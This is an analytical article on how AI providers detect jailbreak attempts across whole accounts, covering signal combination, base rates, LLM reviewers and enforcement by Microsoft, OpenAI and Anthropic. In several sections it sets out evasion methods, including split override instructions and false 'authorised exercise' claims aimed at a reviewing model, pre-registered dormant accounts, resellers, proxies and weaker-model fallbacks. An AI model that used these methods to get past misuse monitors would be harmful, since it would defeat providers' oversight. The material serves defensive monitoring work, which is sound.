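Storage is the smaller expense. At about four characters per token, one user's thousand sessions of 2,000 tokens each take up 8 megabytes, and a million such users need 8 terabytes. A Magnet record with 200 capabilities takes up 25 bytes per user. Limits on how long a provider may keep users' data will probably matter more than the price of disks.

Rereading takes a lot of compute because a model processes the stored text again every time. The table shows how many tokens it reads for one user, assuming it checks the history after every session and each session contains one 2,000-token message unusual enough to enter the memory.

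| Method | After 100 sessions | After 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Read each session once, as Magnet does | 0.2 million | 2 million |
| Reread up to 50 stored messages | 7.6 million | 98 million |
| Reread the full log | 10 million | 1 billion |

A provider can reduce the computation each check needs by saving the model's intermediate calculations for text it has already read. This only works up to the first change in the text, and the model has to process everything after that again. In Azarafrooz's test, on average only 44% of the memory stayed in the same order from one check to the next, so the model had to reprocess more than half. Checking once a day instead of after every session would take less computation but would delay the alarm.

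Clio runs on batches of conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 of them costs $48.81. Finding groups of accounts is therefore fairly cheap, and the main expense is probably the staff who investigate the groups.

### When stored text misleads the detector

Users may write messages to influence the model that reviews their history. CSTM-Bench includes attacks that split an instruction to ignore warnings across messages that look harmless separately, so the reviewing model sees the whole instruction only when it reads the full log. In other attacks, the user claims in the final session that everything before it was an authorised exercise and asks for the alert to be withdrawn. The reviewing model can't check this claim, so the benchmark counts a withdrawn alert as a missed attack.

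Azarafrooz says that a memory of selected messages avoids this weakness of the full log. Such a memory should make separate fragments less likely to end up side by side, but it still passes the user's exact words to the detector's model. The selection rule would probably also keep a message addressed to a reviewer, because it would look unusual in a customer-support chat. Magnet is less vulnerable because its LLM reads only the monitored model's answers, though an answer may quote the user. With any detector, a provider can require a member of staff to close each alert, so that nothing a user writes later can cancel it.

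## Combining the signals into one score

After four months of inactivity, the pesticide account sent 60 prompts in one evening and switched to a new subject. The provider has to combine these three measurements into one estimate of how likely a jailbreak attempt is, so that it can decide which of its millions of accounts to examine more closely.

### Multiplying the likelihood ratios

The rates below are invented.

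| Signal | Accounts making attempts | Innocent accounts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormancy | 20% | 5% | 4 |
| Burst | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| Topic drift | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| All three, if independent | 3% | 0.025% | 120 |

Bayes' rule combines the ratios most simply in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't:

posterior odds = prior odds × 4 × 6 × 5

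The prior odds are the odds that an account is making a jailbreak attempt before the provider looks at the signals, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. If one account in 1,000 is making an attempt, the prior odds are 1 to 999. If the signals multiply those odds by 120, the posterior odds are 120 to 999, a probability of about 11%.

Counting accounts gives the same answer. Among a million accounts, 1,000 are attempting jailbreaks, and 30 of those show all three signals. About 250 of the 999,000 innocent accounts also show all three, so about 11% of the accounts with all three signals (30 of 280) are attempting jailbreaks.

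The ratio of 4 for dormancy may be too high. In *Who Are You?*, Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016) studied how LinkedIn could recognise logins with stolen passwords. Their rough analysis suggested that owners and attackers had very similar distributions of time between logins, which would put the ratio close to 1. The other two signals alone give a probability of only about 3%. But the main experiments left out accounts with no login in a six-month reference period, so the finding may not apply to very long silences.

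### One innocent cause for all three

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent within each group. Among innocent users, for example, a burst would have to be no more likely after a long absence than at any other time. This is clearly wrong for people like the agronomy student, whose return after the summer produces all three signals at once.

If the signals were independent, 0.5% of innocent returning users would show both a burst and a new subject. If the real figure is 8%, all three signals appear on 0.4% of innocent accounts instead of 0.025%. If 3% of attackers still show all three, the likelihood ratio falls from 120 to 7.5, and the probability of a jailbreak attempt falls to about 0.7%.

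The signals are probably correlated among attackers too, since someone who buys an idle account for jailbreaking has reason to start at once, on a subject the old owner never raised. If 10% of attackers show all three signals, the ratio is 25 and the probability is about 2.4%.

| Assumption | Attackers with all three | Innocent accounts with all three | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an attempt |
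|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent in both groups | 30 | 250 | 120 | 11% |
| Correlated among innocent users only | 30 | 3,996 | 7.5 | 0.7% |
| Correlated in both groups | 100 | 3,996 | 25 | 2.4% |

Correlation can also strengthen the evidence. If it were strong enough among attackers, the combined ratio would be above 120. The provider can still multiply ratios if it calculates each one only among accounts that show the signals already counted. In the last row, dormancy contributes its ratio of 4. Among dormant accounts, 50% of attackers and 8% of innocent users show the other two signals, which gives a further ratio of 6.25, compared with 30 if the signals were independent.

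A provider can measure fairly well what share of innocent accounts have all three signals, even without knowing who the attackers are. Nearly all accounts are innocent, so that share is close to the share among all accounts. The share for attackers is much harder to find out, and raising the estimate from 3% to 10% more than triples the result.

Requiring all three signals would also miss 90% to 97% of attackers in this example. A useful score must therefore also rise when only one or two signals are strong.

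### What a low base rate does to precision

Suppose the provider flags every account whose combined score passes a threshold, and this catches 80% of the 1,000 attackers among its million accounts. These numbers are invented too.

| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |

Improving recall raises precision much less than lowering the false-positive rate does. Catching all 1,000 attackers at a 1% false-positive rate would raise precision to only 9.1%. A stricter threshold also misses more attackers, but even if recall fell to 40%, precision at a 0.1% false-positive rate would be about 29%.

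This argument is well known in computer security from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that each day produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so only 20 of the million records are related to an intrusion. Even a detector that flagged all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

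Axelsson also thought that staff would stop taking alarms seriously well before that point. Studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have stopped trusting a device whose alarms were wrong half the time. Nobody had run such experiments in computer security, and people who review chat histories may well tolerate more false alarms than plant operators do. Still, by this standard most reviewers would stop trusting even the detector with 44% precision, because more than half of its alarms are false.

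The base rate depends on what the provider counts. Axelsson counted events in a log, while the example above is based on accounts in a single check. If the provider repeats the check every week with a 1% false-positive rate, and each week's mistakes are independent, an innocent user has about a 41% chance of being flagged at least once in a year.

One response is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. In the example, a second check with the same error rates and independent mistakes would again flag 640 of the 800 attackers but only about 100 of the 9,990 innocent users, raising precision to 86%. But the second check will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes, because an innocent user who has come back with a new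 job will still be asking about it tomorrow.

### Points set by hand

The simplest score gives each signal points and flags an account when the total is high enough. Adding points is the same as multiplying ratios if the points are logarithms of the ratios. With logarithms to base 2, the ratios of 4, 6 and 5 become 2, 2.6 and 2.3 points. Someone with experience of abuse cases can choose rough values without training data, and a reviewer can see at once why the total is high. But adding points also counts the same return to an old account three times, unless the designer lowers the total for signals that tend to occur together.

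Drew, Brautbar and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate version in *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*. The security company CrowdStrike uses it to look for people who misuse its own product. Some use a stolen login to switch off a customer's alerts. Others try ways to get past the product's defences, which is quite similar to searching for a jailbreak.

The system starts with an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random and treats records as unusual if it takes only a few splits to separate them from the rest. It drops the ordinary events and gives the others an anomaly score. But unusual events are often harmless, such as a login through a rare company VPN (a service that routes a user's traffic through another network). CrowdStrike's investigators therefore rated individual risk factors on a scale from "somewhat good" to "extremely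 bad". The system turns these ratings into a separate risk score for each of five data sources, including the browser, the IP address and any open security tickets.

Within each source, the worst category present contributes most, and less serious ones add smaller amounts. If a category contains *n* risk factors, it contributes

W(1 − e^(−αn))

where *W* is the category's weight and *α* controls how quickly further factors stop mattering. With an invented *α* of 1, the first factor contributes 63% of the maximum, the second another 23% and the third 9%.

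This reduces overcounting when several factors have the same cause, but it discounts every extra factor in the category, including those that are independent evidence. It also works only within a source. The system adds the scores of different sources together, so it could still count one cause several times if that cause shows up in the browser, the IP address and the user's actions.

The final score lies between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.86 doesn't mean an 86% chance of abuse. The system rescales the score using the lowest and highest scores in the data, then reduces it for events that look less anomalous.

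Drew and colleagues first tested the system on 28 known cases from a three-month period. It caught 11 of them (39%), while CrowdStrike's existing rules had caught one. It also produced 30% fewer alerts a month. The researchers report the improvement in coverage as 35%, meaning 35 percentage points. They tuned the weights on the same data, so the result probably overstates the system's performance somewhat.

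The live trial is better evidence. Over five months, investigators confirmed 23 of the 173 alerts they reviewed from the new system (13.3%) and 71 of the 1,925 they reviewed from the rules (3.7%). The rules' high-priority alerts had missed 19 of the new system's 23 confirmed cases. The new system was clearly more precise, but about 87% of its reviewed alerts were false, and the rules produced more confirmed alerts in total. The trial doesn't show how much abuse both systems missed.

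### A trained classifier

With enough confirmed cases, a provider can train a classifier to set the weights. If two signals nearly always appear together, the classifier can learn to give the pair little more weight than it would give one of them alone.

The LinkedIn study shows how much this can help. Freeman and colleagues scored each login by multiplying ratios for its IP address and its browser, although they knew the two overlap, since mobile browsers often appear on phone companies' networks. They then used logistic regression to learn weights for the parts of the score. The table shows the share of account takeovers caught at a 10% false-positive rate, using two ways to estimate how likely a user is to log in from an address or browser that has never appeared before.

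| Score | Better estimates | Cruder estimates |
|---|---|---|
| IP address only | 44% | 19% |
| Browser only | 47% | 32% |
| Both, multiplied | 75% | 15% |
| Both, with learned weights | 89% | 43% |

With the cruder estimates, multiplying the two ratios gave a worse result than using either one alone. Combining signals can therefore worsen the result if the ratios are wrong, though learned weights partly corrected this.

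A 10% false-positive rate is tolerable when a flag only triggers an extra login step, such as a code sent by email, but it is far too high for accusing people of jailbreaking. If one account in 1,000 were making an attempt, only 0.9% of the accounts flagged by even the detector with 89% recall would be making one.

Plain logistic regression gives each signal one weight, whichever other signals are present. To account for a burst being weaker evidence of an attack after a long absence, the provider must add a term for that combination or use a more flexible model. Either way, the training data must contain enough attackers with that combination. In the invented example, only 30 to 100 attackers among a million accounts show all three signals, and the provider won't have found all of them.

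### A language model that reads the case

A provider can also give a language model the account's record and prompts, and ask for a verdict. The model might detect that the evening's 60 questions follow the chapters of a toxicology textbook, a pattern that a points total or a classifier using only the three signals would miss. It can then write a summary for the reviewer.

It is less clear whether a language model's verdict can be treated as a probability. In *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, Gabani (2026) reviewed 49 sources on this sort of work, 18 of them on fraud and investigations. None of the 18 reported calibration, meaning whether, for example, about 10% of the cases that a model rates at 10% turn out to be real. A provider needs to know this to set a sensible threshold. Companies may have tested calibration without publishing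 the results, since details of a fraud detector help fraudsters.

The model also has to account for the base rate. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do, but that model is now old. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that models used base rates quite accurately when asked to reason, though their final estimates still differed from the correct ones. *CogBias* also cites evidence that models, like people, do better with counts than with percentages, so it might help to tell the model that 100 attackers and 3,996 innocent users show this pattern.

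Models may be bad at updating their judgment of an account as it sends more prompts. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave models the records of intensive-care patients as their condition changed. Seeing an earlier judgment increased the error in the models' revised estimates more often than it reduced it. The models also reacted more strongly to signs that a patient was getting worse than to equivalent signs of improvement, and changing the prompt didn't make their updating reliable. If models read accounts in the same way, suspicion would be easier to raise than to remove. This is only an analogy from medicine, but it is a reason to have the model reassess the evidence without seeing its previous verdict.

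The prompts, like the stored histories in CSTM-Bench, may also contain instructions for the model that reads them. Gabani describes a competition in which instructions hidden in material a model was processing worked on all 13 leading models tested, in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts.

It seems safer to ask the model a narrower question, such as whether the 60 prompts are separate questions or rewordings of one refused request. The provider can measure how often the model gives each answer for ordinary accounts, then use the answer as one more signal in a classifier that calculates the score.

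### Learning mainly from flagged accounts

All these methods need confirmed cases, at least to check whether they work. A provider learns the truth mainly about the accounts it flagged, because its staff examine those.

In the example with a 1% false-positive rate, staff would review 10,790 accounts and confirm 800 attackers. The other 200 attackers would stay labelled as innocent users in the data. If the provider then tested its detector on the confirmed cases, recall would appear to be 100% when it was really 80%.

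The provider can remedy this by reviewing a sample of unflagged accounts, with extra accounts chosen from just below the threshold. This should find more attackers than a purely random sample for the same effort, and the provider can correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. Only about one unflagged account in 4,900 belongs to an attacker, so reviewing 5,000 at random would find about one on average.

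Biased labels can make a signal look stronger than it is. Suppose the provider reviews only dormant accounts. In the invented example, it would find at most 200 of the 1,000 attackers, all on dormant accounts, and would record everyone else as innocent. The likelihood ratio for dormancy in these data would be 20 instead of 4. A classifier trained on these data would flag even more dormant accounts, and the next round of reviews would seem to confirm that it was right.

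The LinkedIn data show the opposite effect. LinkedIn already used the user's country to help decide which logins to block. Among the takeovers that got past this defence, 6.7% of logins came from a country new to the account, compared with 3.7% of legitimate logins, a ratio of only 1.8. But in an attack by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that the defence had mostly blocked, 99% of attempts came from a new country, a ratio of about 27. Someone who looked only at the successful takeovers would conclude that a new country hardly matters and might remove the check that was stopping the botnet.

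Freeman and colleagues couldn't fix this by labelling every blocked login as an attack, because they had reason to believe most blocked logins weren't takeover attempts. CrowdStrike drew its 28 cases from four sources: confirmed alerts from the old rules, reports from staff who search for threats, manual investigations, and attacks staged by its staff. Staged attacks are useful because the company knows about them even if the detector misses them, but they resemble real attacks only as far as staff can guess what attackers do.

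### When the detector gets out of date

Even a detector trained on perfect labels gets worse as attackers change their methods. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this for a detector that judges single prompts, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from ten months of 2023. They trained the detector on the first month and left it unchanged for the other nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

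They then retrained the detector every week on its own predictions, with no hand labelling after the first month. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the unchanged detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period. The retrained one missed 0.3%, the same as when it was retrained on correct labels.

This result is surprisingly good, because any jailbreak the detector misses is labelled benign in the next week's training data. Retraining worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each week's detector to recognise most of the next week's. With one week of human labels to start from instead of a month, the retrained detector couldn't reach a 0.1% false-positive rate. At a 1% rate it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% for a detector that had never been retrained.

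The slow change may also partly reflect how the researchers built the dataset. They made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by combining different harmful requests with 76 templates, sampled by votes from a public website. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or adapt to it.

When Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two automated attack methods that weren't in the dataset, it caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers. A second detector, which doesn't learn from labels, caught 51% and 79%. It takes a prompt that has produced a harmful answer, replaces the harmful request with ten others and checks whether the same wording makes a model answer those too. Its results could provide new training examples that don't depend on what the first detector already recognises.

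The study doesn't test account-level signals, which could go out of date for a different reason. The spread of coding agents has changed how many prompts an innocent account sends, so a provider would have to keep updating its data on ordinary users as well as on attackers. Piet and colleagues tested suspicious prompts by running them again, which can show that a prompt's wording gets past a model's training, but no similar experiment can show why an account became active again after four months. To find out, the provider needs a person to review the case or some way of asking the owner.

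## What providers do with a flagged account

An 11% chance that someone is attempting a jailbreak may justify checking their next few prompts more carefully, but it is a poor reason to close their account. Providers describe responses that include, in increasing order of severity, extra automated checks, switching the user to a weaker model, a warning, identity verification, suspension and a report to the police.

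The more a response would harm an innocent user, the surer a provider should be before using it. Suppose a wrongful ban does nine times as much harm as leaving a real attacker alone. If *p* is the probability of a jailbreak attempt, a ban is worthwhile only when *p* > 9(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 90%. Suppose also that delaying an innocent user's prompts for an extra check does a fiftieth as much harm as leaving an attacker alone, and that the check would stop a real attacker. The threshold for the check is then about 2%. In the invented example, the estimates for accounts with all three signals were 0.7%, 2.4% and 11%. The two higher estimates would justify the delay, but none would justify a ban.

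### Microsoft's four steps

Microsoft publishes a fairly full description of what happens between a flag and a decision. The description covers models it sells through Azure, its cloud service, so the "customer" is normally a business. Microsoft divides the process into four stages: content classification, abuse pattern capture, review and decision, and notification and action.

Content classification is prompt-level filtering. Classifiers check prompts and responses for harmful text and images, and label what they find by category and severity.

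Abuse pattern capture uses algorithms to turn these results into a score for the account, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether the customer's behaviour looks deliberate, and how the pattern is developing. Microsoft gives recurring jailbreak attempts as an example of deliberate behaviour likely to raise the score. This is similar to counting repeated refusals, which seemed the most useful way to detect a burst. Microsoft's list doesn't include dormancy or changes of subject, but it is presented only as a set of examples.

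It also doesn't give the weights, the threshold or the period over which it counts. These matter a lot for large customers, because a score based on the number of flags would penalise them for the false flags that build up on any busy account.

At Microsoft, an AI model such as an LLM may by default review a sample of the flagged prompts and responses. If the automated review isn't confident enough or isn't available, a Microsoft employee may look at the case and can confirm or correct the result. Microsoft describes the model's task as confirming the system's analysis, but doesn't say whether the model is shown that analysis before giving its own verdict. If it is, its review could be less independent.

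Finally, Microsoft emails the customer. It usually gives the customer a chance to explain the behaviour or fix the problem, except in severe or recurring cases. If the abuse continues, Microsoft may suspend or end the customer's access.

A business that receives this email may have to find one person among thousands of users. Microsoft's abuse monitoring doesn't identify that person, because it analyses each Azure resource as a whole. A separate tool scores individual users if the customer's app sends a code for each one. In *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service*, Qiyang (2024) explained that the score is a weighted combination of results from small classifiers and LLM prompts. The tool would then select either everyone above a threshold or the *N* users with the highest scores.

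Selecting the top *N* users produces *N* suspects even when everyone is innocent. If an app has two attackers among its 5,000 users and the tool lists 20 people, at least 18 of those 20 are innocent. Microsoft now scales the score from 0 to 1 and shows how it has changed over time. It advises customers to check the result against other evidence before they slow down or suspend anyone.

### Extra checks and weaker models

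OpenAI runs additional automated checks on some requests about cybersecurity or biology. The user waits longer, and then either receives the answer or learns that the service can't show it. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it might run these checks because of the content of the current request or response, or because of a high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests that its systems had identified as potentially risky.

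After such a burst, the checks could run for a while on every request the account sent to two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, whatever the subject. Once GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, the checks could apply across ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so activity in one could slow down the other. The period had no fixed end date, because new risky requests could extend it.

If the pesticide account had sent its 60 prompts under these rules, and OpenAI's systems had judged enough of them risky, the owner might have had to wait longer for help with a cover letter the next morning. That would be a minor inconvenience for an innocent owner. If the owner were an attacker, the earlier attempts would cause the check to apply even to a reworded prompt that looked harmless by itself.

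A user who didn't want to wait could sometimes retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable version that didn't use these checks. Presumably OpenAI thought Luna's answers would be less useful to an attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar fallback to weaker models. A researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the help was limited and mostly clerical. The company has an interest in saying so, but the estimate seems plausible for models that couldn't do expert-level biology. Using weaker models made the help less valuable but didn't stop the project.

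It isn't clear whether OpenAI still applies checks to whole accounts. As of the end of July 2026, its help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* covers ChatGPT, Codex and the API but no longer mentions the volume trigger, the account-wide checks or the option of a weaker model. OpenAI may have dropped the rule. Its *Cyber Safety* described an earlier system that rerouted some Codex requests to GPT-5.2, and included a plan to move away from account-level checks. OpenAI may instead have kept the rule but stopped describing it, because publishing a trigger helps attackers avoid it.

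### Warnings and lost access

OpenAI has a more formal process for API customers. It sorts their requests to GPT-5 by risk, currently focusing on biology and chemistry. An organisation that repeatedly sends requests rated high-risk receives an error and a warning email. If the requests continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

If the app marks each request with a safety identifier, OpenAI can act against a single user. It may first delay the response while it runs more checks. When it is highly confident that a user has broken the rules, it blocks their identifier, and it says it currently has no way to unblock one. This is harsh on anyone flagged by mistake, but a determined attacker may easily get around the block by signing up again with a different email address, which would normally produce a new identifier. OpenAI therefore asks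 apps to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

The rules for OpenAI's specialist cybersecurity models are more lenient. When suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may withdraw access temporarily, apparently for seven days, and support staff can restore it sooner. If an app supplies identifiers for its users, OpenAI may restrict only the user involved, after warnings and a human review. OpenAI admits that it is still calibrating the system and may flag legitimate security work.

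OpenAI doesn't say how many risky requests it takes to reach either threshold. It has introduced new cybersecurity rules with newer models, but still describes the process for biology and chemistry in terms of GPT-5, so it's unclear whether the same warning period applies to GPT-6.

### Identity verification

Identity verification is a greater burden on users than a delay, because they have to hand over personal information. OpenAI requires separate approval as well as a verified identity for its specialist cybersecurity models. It recommends that companies building apps on its models normally require users to register and log in, and says that requiring a credit card or an ID card further reduces the risk of misuse.

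Identity verification would help with the pesticide account only if the provider had earlier information to compare with the new evidence. If the owner had verified their identity when they opened the account, a thief would find it hard to pass the same check. If they hadn't, the thief could submit their own documents and become the verified owner. And if the owner was the one misusing the account, they would pass easily. Verification still makes it harder for a banned person to come back, since most people have only one identity.

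### Bans when intent is uncertain

Anthropic's threat report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its cases concern biology, and in each the research could have had a medical purpose.

Anthropic began one investigation in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The researchers appeared from the application to be civilians, but the work would take place at a military research institute. This combination led Anthropic to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every request. Anthropic found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform hid its location by routing traffic through the United States,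 and its developers also used accounts from grey-market resellers.

In another case, somebody created an account from a random email address shortly before using it, then resold access to more than a dozen customers. Together they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers let this through because the application focused on weakening the virus. A dormancy check wouldn't have flagged the account because it was new. The volume of messages pointed to the reseller, as did logins through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used.

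The remaining two cases involved venoms and toxins. One researcher built a collection of venom peptides and a system for optimising them, with the stated aim of developing painkillers and other medicines. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic's classifier allowed most of this work by design, because it targets known weapons that a novice might try to make. These two cases were therefore mostly not jailbreak attempts.

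Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported regions. It doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it accepts that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such technical work. More generally, it says the users' efforts to hide their location and purpose were part of what made the cases concerning.

Anthropic can enforce the regional rule without proving what anyone intended, but a disguised location is poor evidence of dangerous research. Anyone who uses Claude from an unsupported country has to hide where they are, including students who want help with an ordinary programming project, so the likelihood ratio of a disguised location among these users must be close to 1. Hiding the purpose of the work is probably better evidence, though a scientist might also be vague to protect unpublished results.

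Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A provider that banned everyone connected with these institutions would mostly ban people doing harmless work, although it might still have legal or regional reasons to exclude them.

A case outside biology is more relevant to the account-level signals. A group of Russian freelancers opened accounts between late 2025 and early 2026, and in mid-May 2026 began using Claude to build software for a swarm of armed drones. Anthropic banned every account it could link to the group, nine in all, eight of which had been used only for ordinary freelance work. A check for dormancy or topic drift might look for a gap like the several months between opening the accounts and starting the weapons work. But Anthropic doesn't say whether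 the account used for the drones had been idle or used for other subjects during that time. It says only that internal investigations uncovered the activity.

These are some of the most notable cases, not a representative sample. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and then studied in detail aren't representative either, because Anthropic chose accounts for which it had enough information about the attackers' techniques. It found them through both automated safeguards and human investigation, so their detection doesn't show how well account behaviour alone would have identified them.

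### Reports to the police

OpenAI uses a much stricter test for contacting the police than for closing an account. Staff who review a conversation flagged for possible violence can dismiss the case, send it for a deeper investigation or ban the user. A ban may extend to the person's other accounts. OpenAI says it notifies law enforcement when conversations show an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

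Most jailbreak attempts wouldn't meet this standard, because asking for forbidden information doesn't show that anyone is about to use it. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons in the year or so from summer 2025. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of the cases to the authorities, and the law didn't require it to report them. Some users had already received step-by-step guides by the time they were suspended.

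Providers may also share their findings when they aren't reporting someone for an imminent crime. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic passed its findings to government authorities and to other AI companies that the platform had used. Sharing seems sensible when someone uses several companies' models, because each company sees only part of the activity. But if one provider misjudges an innocent user, that user could lose access to the others.

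### What reviewers are allowed to see

Business customers often don't want a provider to keep logs of their use, because their prompts may contain medical records, legal advice or details of unreleased products.

Microsoft says its automated review doesn't store the prompts and responses it processes. Those kept for human review are separated by customer resource and stored in the customer's region. Authorised employees can open them only if the monitoring system has flagged them or they form part of a possible pattern of abuse. A manager must approve access, and the employee must use a secure workstation to retrieve individual requests by ID. For services deployed in the European Economic Area, these employees must also be located there.

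These protections for customers are reasonable, but they probably make it harder to compare an account with its own past, because a reviewer who can open only flagged requests won't see months of ordinary ones. The May 2026 version of Microsoft's data privacy page doesn't give a retention period in days.

Microsoft offers some customers "modified abuse monitoring", under which it neither stores prompts for human review nor lets its employees read them. This is available only to customers who are managed by a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and Microsoft may set stricter conditions for some advanced models. Automated systems can still examine prompts as they arrive. If they find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review to reduce that risk.

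Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human review. It doesn't explain how the system recognises recurring abuse without stored prompts. The system could keep only counts and severity scores, which take up little space and don't reveal what anyone wrote. Those would be enough to detect a burst of flagged prompts but not a change of subject.

OpenAI offers some API customers zero data retention. For its cybersecurity models, OpenAI can block individual requests from these customers and limit their access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. Blocking requests one at a time makes sense when a provider can't read them later.

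The chikungunya platform used this kind of arrangement, a zero-data-retention service, to hide the content of its traffic. Its customers kept reaching Claude through such services even after Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology will require some data retention, as well as information about accounts and institutions. These requirements would mainly burden legitimate customers with confidential work, who presumably far outnumber people hiding dangerous research.

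### What a ban is worth

Banning an account rarely stops a determined person permanently, so a provider needs a way to measure the delay it causes. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose one in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In their example, a hypothetical developer hires people to try to get past its safeguards, measures how long it takes them, and estimates how many real attackers would give up.

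Suppose a harmful project requires *r* answers from the model, and the attacker can use *Q* answers a day. Without safeguards, this takes *r*/*Q* days. If evading the safeguards for long enough to get all *r* answers takes a further *E*(*r*) days, the total is

T(r) = r/Q + E(r)

With *r* = 50, *Q* = 10 and *E*(50) = 20, the project takes 25 days instead of five. The delay gives the provider more time to notice the project and fix the weakness behind it. It may also deter people who would have continued for five days but not for 25.

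*E* depends on how quickly the provider bans each account and how long the attacker needs to replace it. Suppose the attacker already has a working jailbreak, so bans are the only obstacle. The provider closes each account after 10 harmful requests, and each replacement takes five days to get. The attacker needs four replacements to send 50 requests, which gives the 20 days in the example. The table shows the total time for other invented values.

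| Harmful requests before each ban | Replacement accounts needed | Total time if each takes 5 days | Total time if each takes 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 10 days | 5.0 days |
| 10 | 4 | 25 days | 5.2 days |
| 5 | 9 | 50 days | 5.4 days |

Faster detection helps a great deal only when accounts are hard to replace. If an attacker can buy a new login within an hour, banning each account after five requests instead of 25 delays the project by only eight hours. In that case, the provider would do better to make new accounts harder to obtain, or to use the first account to recognise the attacker's next one.

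Real replacement times probably vary widely. In the chikungunya case, the operator regained access within days of the ban, and within weeks was developing the platform using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. Anthropic also found that the operator had changed the software to send sensitive biology prompts to other companies' more permissive models. If an attacker can switch to an equally useful model in two days, the first provider can delay the project by only about two days, however many times it bans the attacker.

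The attacker can also do much of the waiting in advance. Someone who registers five accounts in January and leaves them unused until June can switch to the next one as soon as the provider closes the current one. This cuts the 20 days to almost nothing, even if each account took five days to obtain. A dormancy check could restore some of the delay by triggering extra checks when each account becomes active, but the attacker could avoid it by sending a few harmless prompts from every account each week.

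## Innocent users who are flagged

An innocent user who is banned by mistake can lose years of conversations, unspent credit and a tool they need for work. Innocent users usually have only one account and don't expect to lose it, while someone who plans to misuse a model can keep spare accounts.

Providers have admitted a few mistakes and the press has reported other cases, but many of the public cases rest on a single post by the person affected. People who broke the rules have a reason to deny it, so a user's word alone is weak evidence that the provider was wrong.

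### Codex users moved to a weaker model

In February 2026, OpenAI began moving some users of its coding agent, Codex, from GPT-5.3-Codex to a weaker model, GPT-5.2, at first without telling them. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. It added classifiers to detect suspicious cyber activity and reroute high-risk traffic.

OpenAI expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic", and accepted that they might occasionally catch legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that requires individual users to verify their identity.

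One subscriber reported in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, that Codex suddenly became slower on 12 February and its answers felt different. The subscriber turned on logging and found GPT-5.2 named in the record of a response. According to a follow-up in the thread, the problem came back even after identity verification. The log is good evidence that OpenAI had switched the model, but it doesn't show whether a classifier had flagged the subscriber's work or, if so, whether the flag was wrong.

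A bug reportedly also led OpenAI to flag some people for cyber abuse by mistake. OpenAI appears to have fixed it quickly, and most of those affected apparently didn't have to do anything to get the model back. OpenAI's page about the measures confirms the rerouting and the risk of false flags, but doesn't mention the bug.

OpenAI asked users to report mistaken reroutings, but some probably went unreported because users weren't notified and could assume the model was just slow that day. A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted an OpenAI message promising notices in all its Codex products. OpenAI added them first to a test version of the command-line tool.

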